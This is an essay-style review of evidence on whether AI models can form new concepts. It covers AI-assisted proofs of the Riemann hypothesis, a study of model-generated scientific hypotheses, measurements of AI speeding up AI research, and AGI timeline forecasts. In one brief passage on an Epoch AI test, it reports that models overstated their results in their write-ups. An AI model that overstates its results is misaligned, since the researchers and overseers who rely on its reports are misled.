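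Claude made progress on the zeros in August with hardly any expert direction. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On the second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, it combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work that had made a 1973 method work without assuming the hypothesis. Claude's own step was to treat the zeros on and off the line in one calculation.

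An expert guided the proof of the hypothesis itself. In the note announcing it on 20 November, Alpöge writes that he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he led the work to the analogous situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for number systems that wrap around like a clock. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, if a root of multiplicity m counts m times. Suppose someone builds a polynomial for which all N solutions of an equation are roots of multiplicity m. Then

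N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

For example, if the degree is 12 and the multiplicity is 3, there can be at most four solutions. High multiplicity therefore gives a tight limit. But mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

The proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Alpöge writes that ideas from the simplified setting "led us" to try such chains, and he credits Claude with suggesting the length, which is √X for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. One of the starting points also came from an AI system. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a construction that OpenAI announced on 6 October; the timeline ends 41 days later.

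Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. It is therefore weaker evidence than the unit distance result for what a model can do alone. But a reader in Demski's discussion warned against giving people all the credit for joint insights. If people get all the credit until a model can do every part of the work alone, steady progress will look like a sudden jump.

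### What 17 million lines leave unexplained

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without an accompanying paper. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's core program accepted all 175,187 files, and that a second checker, written independently by other programmers, also found no errors. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so these checks make the theorem secure.

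The proof lacks an explanation. The code has no comments, and Alpöge decided not to publish a prose version that ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the announcement, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the code was the only reason to take the note seriously. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*.

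Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Readers can see what must be true for the argument to work, but they would need the code to confirm that it is true, and even then they would not learn why it is true.

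This may not last. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. A proof can become shorter through a better concept or through deleting repetition, and line counts alone don't show which happened. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

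If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely the substitute for multiplicity. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method are old, but the chain gives "multiplicity" a meaning among the whole numbers, where it had none. Hamilton and Cayley extended the meaning of multiplication in a comparable way. Whether the substitute becomes a concept or remains a trick depends on whether mathematicians can state it simply and use it elsewhere. Alpöge thinks the right concepts are still missing, and regards any real difficulty as a sign that the present set-up is bad.

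### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* without human help. He would win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance of such papers below 25%. He conceded in August 2026. In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said that no AI had quite done it yet, but he expected it very soon.

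The best work by AI covered what Litt called "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", though he had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He thinks models still lack many of the skills people use in good research, but are so far ahead of people in other respects, such as knowing the literature, that these strengths can make up for the missing skills.

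If he is right, a famous proof is weak evidence that a model can form concepts, since the model may have found the proof another way. Benson-Tilsen can use this point, but a missing ability also matters less if a model can do without it. Someone who says that models will never solve a certain kind of problem because they cannot form concepts has to show that solving it requires forming concepts.

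### Is an unread proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the Lean code is not a proof in the sense that matters. In their view, a proof gives people their own reasons to believe a theorem, rather than someone else's word for it. People must therefore be able to understand the proof and explain it to one another. No one has read the 17 million lines of Lean code, so mathematicians who rely on them are trusting a machine.

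De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians who use tools from fields they do not know well often trust their colleagues, but argue that anyone could, in principle, check an ordinary proof themselves. Lean lets anyone rerun the check, but doing so does not help them understand the proof.

The objection has little bearing on whether a model had a new idea, though it describes well what mathematicians want. Suppose that in 2028 a mathematician turns Claude's argument into a clear 60-page paper. By De Toffoli and Duede's standard, the hypothesis would then have a proof, although Claude would have done nothing further. Their standard depends on what readers can do with an argument, so it cannot show what went into finding the argument.

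Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, also puts understanding first, though he doesn't deny that AI produces proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he said that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove something and more about digesting proofs, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". He called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly. This weakness is relevant to whether AI can form new concepts, because much of turning an argument into a concept is picking out what is interesting in it. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur who has solved several Erdős problems with AI, says that models are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his final proofs are simpler and more general than theirs.

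Aaronson objects to people who deny that AI will do something, dismiss it once AI has done it, and then name the next thing. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. His complaint is fair to anyone who said in 2025 that AI would not settle an important conjecture and now asks for understanding instead, but it is less fair to Wyeth, whose standard was conceptual knowledge from the beginning.

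### Hypotheses outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, AI has most clearly sped up discovery where results are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts 36 security flaws reported in the widely used program cURL by late June 2026, compared with 9 in all of 2025, and links 15 of the 36 to AI. Most scientific hypotheses are expensive to test, so researchers have asked scientists to judge them instead.

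*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and the background facts, and the researchers removed anything that gave away the paper's own hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 language models, which proposed their own hypotheses. The papers' authors then each rated five of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided usable ratings.

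The clearest difference was in null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for instance that a popular treatment does nothing. The scientists had proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this from the scientific literature, which seldom includes negative results. Since human scientists rarely propose null hypotheses either, this looks like an exaggerated human habit rather than a missing ability.

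Models without reasoning training tended to propose similar hypotheses, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the scientists'. If models could only repeat a fixed store of concepts, that alone would not explain why reasoning training makes such a difference. However, varied hypotheses are easy to produce and are not necessarily good.

The ratings cannot show whether models have better or worse ideas than people, because the scientists rated only the models' hypotheses and not one another's. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that seemed likely to be true over novel ones, and were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, so a strange new concept might have scored badly even if it was right. Some of the models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

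Models did poorly as judges. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.35 at most) and rarely fell near the bottom of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. A system that generates and judges its own ideas would therefore keep too many bad ones.

Formal mathematics avoids this problem. When Alessandro Masullo circulated a rival 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements, and that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Models may be able to learn some of the judgment, because Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the experts' preferences and it predicted them better than the leading general models did.

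### Which versions of the claim survive

Wyeth's statement that language models had never done anything important is no longer true. Taken literally, his first standard was met in January 2026, and the unit distance result in May makes his statement hard to defend under any interpretation. That result also refutes the claims that models cannot connect distant fields and that they cannot produce a technique on which others build. These conclusions hold however one divides the credit for the work on the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge provided much of the direction.

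The claim that models cannot form concepts as good as a human scientist's is still untested, because solving an open problem doesn't require a new concept. Benson-Tilsen said that he would be alarmed if mathematicians began to take many new concepts from models' reasoning. So far they have taken at least one technique, from the unit distance proof, and the substitute for multiplicity may be a concept. That doesn't meet his condition, but most of these proofs are only weeks or months old, so it is too early to say that models have failed to meet it. Zahavy's version of the claim is about physics, so no theorem can refute it. Bao and colleagues' study doesn't test it either, since they supplied the puzzles and nobody tested the answers.

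Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, imagines an AI that has learned only the mathematics known in London in 1550, and doubts that anyone would expect it to arrive at set-theoretic forcing, a method from the 1960s for showing that some statements cannot be proved or disproved. He argues that mathematics does not simply extrapolate from its past, because practical needs, taste and negotiation among mathematicians all change its direction. But no mathematician alive in 1550 could have arrived at forcing either. It took a community of mathematicians four centuries, and nobody has yet let a community of models retrain on one another's work for a long time.

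It is also uncertain whether models can choose important questions. People posed every problem in the table, and even when a prompt is vague, the result can depend on human experts to choose the problem and check the answer. Claude's work on the zeta function is a partial exception, because Sumner asked Claude to work on the whole hypothesis and Claude found a smaller problem that it could solve. But mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so Claude did not have to work out that the smaller problem was worth solving.

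## What a remaining limit would mean for AI timelines

Even if the sceptics are right that models cannot form concepts as well as a good scientist, or learn a job as an employee does, AGI might not be far off. That depends on how long it will take to supply the missing ability or find a way to do without it. People who agree about what models lack often disagree about how long that will take.

### From a missing ability to a date

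Dwarkesh Patel has given the clearest dates. In his June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. In December 2025 he wrote that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, which keeps his second estimate near 2032. He also thinks that if AGI arrives soon, it will most likely be by about 2030, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing at the current rate. His argument therefore supports 2032 over 2027, but gives little reason to expect AGI to take many decades.

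The gap he described has since narrowed. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game.

In his 2025 debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued against confidence in short timelines. If nobody knows which ideas are missing, nobody can be sure whether they are a few years or decades away. He would change his mind most if models produced new concepts, but he said his timelines would also shorten somewhat if a model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on about ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years.

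Demski had already changed his mind about part of this. He used to think that transformers could not represent human concepts, and so had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one rule. If so, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears should not have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. But models in the BabyLM competition, which allows at most 100 million words of training text, did match it. Demski concluded that a larger effort of the same kind might reach GPT-4's level.

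Steven Byrnes makes the most sweeping argument about fixed weights, but he does not conclude from it that AGI is far off. He thinks a different kind of AI could go from a few obscure papers to superintelligence with little warning. When one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, Byrnes replied that in 2018 language models were little more than a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, language models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The sceptic answered that a lot of progress in seven years is not necessarily enough. That is true, but it hardly justifies a probability below 0.1%.

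Another researcher, who debated Byrnes online, had often argued that in-context learning without weight changes would not be enough. This researcher still thinks so, but wrote that the obvious conclusions from that view had "harmed my predictive performance", and now leans towards betting that small changes will be enough, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning. Even a correct argument about what a model with fixed weights cannot do may be a poor guide to what developers will build around such a model.

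### Doing without the missing ability

A missing ability doesn't delay AI progress if other strengths can make up for it. Daniel Litt explained AI's success in mathematics this way, and Ryan Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as people do. The argument is strongest where a program can check the results, because AI can then compensate for poor judgment by making many attempts.

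Other work makes this less plausible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

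Designing a good test requires judging what is worth measuring, and models lacked similar judgment when they rated scientific hypotheses. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. These results therefore show a weakness in late 2026, but not how long it will last.

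### How soon might a successor arrive?

Scott Alexander asks what would follow if AGI did need a new approach. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If an advance is t years old, the chance that a successor of similar importance arrives within the next s years is

P = s / (t + s).

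Setting P to 25% gives s = t/3. Transformers date from 2017, so they were nine years old in 2026, and the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so it was 16 years old, and the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of that size should take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

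The same formula gives a 25% chance that transformers will go at least 27 years without a successor, and a 25% chance that deep learning will go at least 48. Anyone who worries about 2029 because of this rule should also plan for the possibility that transformers still have no successor in 2053.

One way to test the rule is to apply it to the past. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who used the rule in 1976 would have given a 25% chance of a successor by 1979, about 30 years before deep learning arrived. The prediction "within t/3 years" was correct only if made from 1999 on, in the last quarter of the gap. In the seven-year gap before transformers, it was correct only from 2015 on, again the last quarter.

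That pattern follows from arithmetic, because the prediction is right during exactly the last quarter of any gap that has ended, or 25% of the time. The rule would do equally well for the gaps between earthquakes, so passing this test is not evidence about AI. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only how old an advance is, but AI researchers know more than that.

Other ways of counting the same history give different estimates. Two advances as large as transformers or deep learning arrived in the 50 years after 1967, or one every 25 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 11%. Alexander's list also has three advances in the 14 years after 2010, including training chatbots with human feedback and reasoning in a chain of thought. At that rate the chance is 47%, though some of those advances were smaller. His 25% lies between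 these figures, and the right estimate depends mostly on how big the missing advance has to be.

A successor would also have to supply the missing ability. If there is an even chance that the next big advance does so, the chance of getting the ability from it within three years falls from 25% to about 12%. Developers would then need time to use it. Transformers took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that most of that time went into building bigger models, which companies already have the computing power to do quickly. He also considers the objection that easy discoveries come first, and replies that the number of researchers has usually grown fast enough to make up for this and that AI will add to the workforce.

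### Is AI speeding up the search?

If AI speeds up AI research, past progress is a poor guide to how long the missing advance will take. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

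Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is little change, to 2.9 times. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure: earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

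Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the idea that progress jumped suddenly once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Someone who looks only at released models could argue for that idea.

Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Filled in with simple numbers, it runs as follows:

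1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To get four units instead of two while computing still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. They must therefore improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). With the same computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
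3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But people judge their own speed-up badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

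A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), does not rely on impressions. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models released in the same year, so the total benefit of using AI could be much larger. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, which had a clear numerical goal.

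### Where AI researchers still fail

Models do much worse when they have to produce the research idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. In their write-ups, the models overstated their results.

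This is a demanding standard because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human ideas for new training methods do not. A human team with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace the best researchers, but weaker evidence about how they compare with average ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents date from July at the latest, but the result is what someone who doubts that models can innovate conceptually would predict.

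These failures are compatible with METR's estimate if people choose what to try and AI does most of the other work. Suppose testing an idea takes one week of thinking and nine weeks of engineering. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks instead of ten, which is about five times faster. If thinking takes five of the ten weeks, even instant engineering only doubles the pace.

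By the same arithmetic, researchers can work ten times faster overall, as Cotra's figure implies, only if the part of their work that AI does not speed up takes at most a tenth of their time. So either deciding what to try takes little time at Anthropic, or AI helps with those decisions more than the two tests suggest, or Cotra's figure is too high.

How much AI could help remove a remaining limit depends on the research required. If models lack continual learning, developing it may mostly take many well-defined experiments on memory and training, which AI already speeds up. If they lack conceptual innovation, developing it may itself require new concepts. AI would then help researchers test their ideas sooner but not come up with better ones. Faster testing would still help, because a researcher who learns in two weeks that an idea is wrong can move on to the next one.

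Computing power for experiments could also become the constraint. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent such a speed-up, but that a shortage could still appear later. He therefore greatly changed his forecast of when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of whether progress would then accelerate into an intelligence explosion.

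### How far to trust the trend in task length

Many forecasts extend METR's trend in task length, which had reached 27 hours in November and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The lengths are rough because, when METR updated its method in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

The rate of growth is more reliable than the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the rate while allowing for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

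The same increase in the time a task takes people can mean different increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on early progress than on recent progress, because the best models had moved past the 2-to-30-minute range by 2025.

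A more serious objection is that the tasks differ from real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, METR's trend implies task lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

If that ratio stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmark about 18 months later, because that is how long it takes to make up a factor of 33 at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the lengths at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If this continues, a forecast based on the benchmark will be wrong by more each year. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but this is the kind of evidence that would show that a remaining limit matters. Epoch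 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly warns that the measures on which it found faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the summer of 2025, progress looked slower than the boldest forecasts had predicted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that models might be completing eight-hour tasks by August, but GPT-5 managed two hours and 17 minutes. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the *AI 2027* scenario required a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by the end of that month, when the best model scored about 75%.

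Since then, most of the errors have been in the other direction. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that models would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too cautious. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but her forecast may have been better than she thought.

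*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. By November the length was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed. Forecasters also underestimated AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

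Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had also become too cautious in their forecasts. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the original scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

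Forecasters were too optimistic in 2025 and too cautious in 2026, so this record does not show that short timelines are right. But it does count against inferring that progress will soon stall because models lack some ability. Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Litt had already conceded his bet about AI and mathematics in August, years before its deadline. Both happened before anyone had settled whether models could form new concepts.

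### Three kinds of forecast

People use "timeline" for forecasts of at least three things: AGI, automated AI research and economic effects. Most of the recent change has been in forecasts of automated AI research. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

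Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives February 2027. In a typical run of the adjusted model, AI already chooses experiments as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' results, so the February date deserves less weight. Lifland and colleagues also say that METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else. Cotra and Davidson were reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement adds less than it would if they had relied on separate evidence.

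Surveys of researchers give much later dates, but they are older. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and, separately, when machines would be able to do every job. The combined answers were 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Small changes in a question's wording can therefore affect forecasts more than the arguments about limits do.

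| What would arrive | Forecast | Source | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 |
| AGI | Even odds within three years | *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 |
| AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 | Patel | June 2025 |
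| Machines better than people at every task | Even odds by 2047 | Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 |
| Machines that can do every occupation | Even odds by 2116 | Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 |

None of these forecasts covers when AI will be doing the work in practice. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said that hospitals should stop training them. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Patel rejects slow adoption as a general explanation for AI's limited economic effects. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI that could learn a job like a good employee would be easier to hire than a person. In 2025 he guessed that AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs if progress stopped at that point.

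A lack of continual learning would mostly delay AI's economic effects, because employers want workers who get to know their business. It would delay the automation of AI research less, because that research produces many clear results that developers can use to train the next model. A lack of conceptual innovation would hardly delay AI that does ordinary office work, which seldom needs new concepts. It could delay AI that takes over research completely, and it would rule out AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense while the limit lasted.
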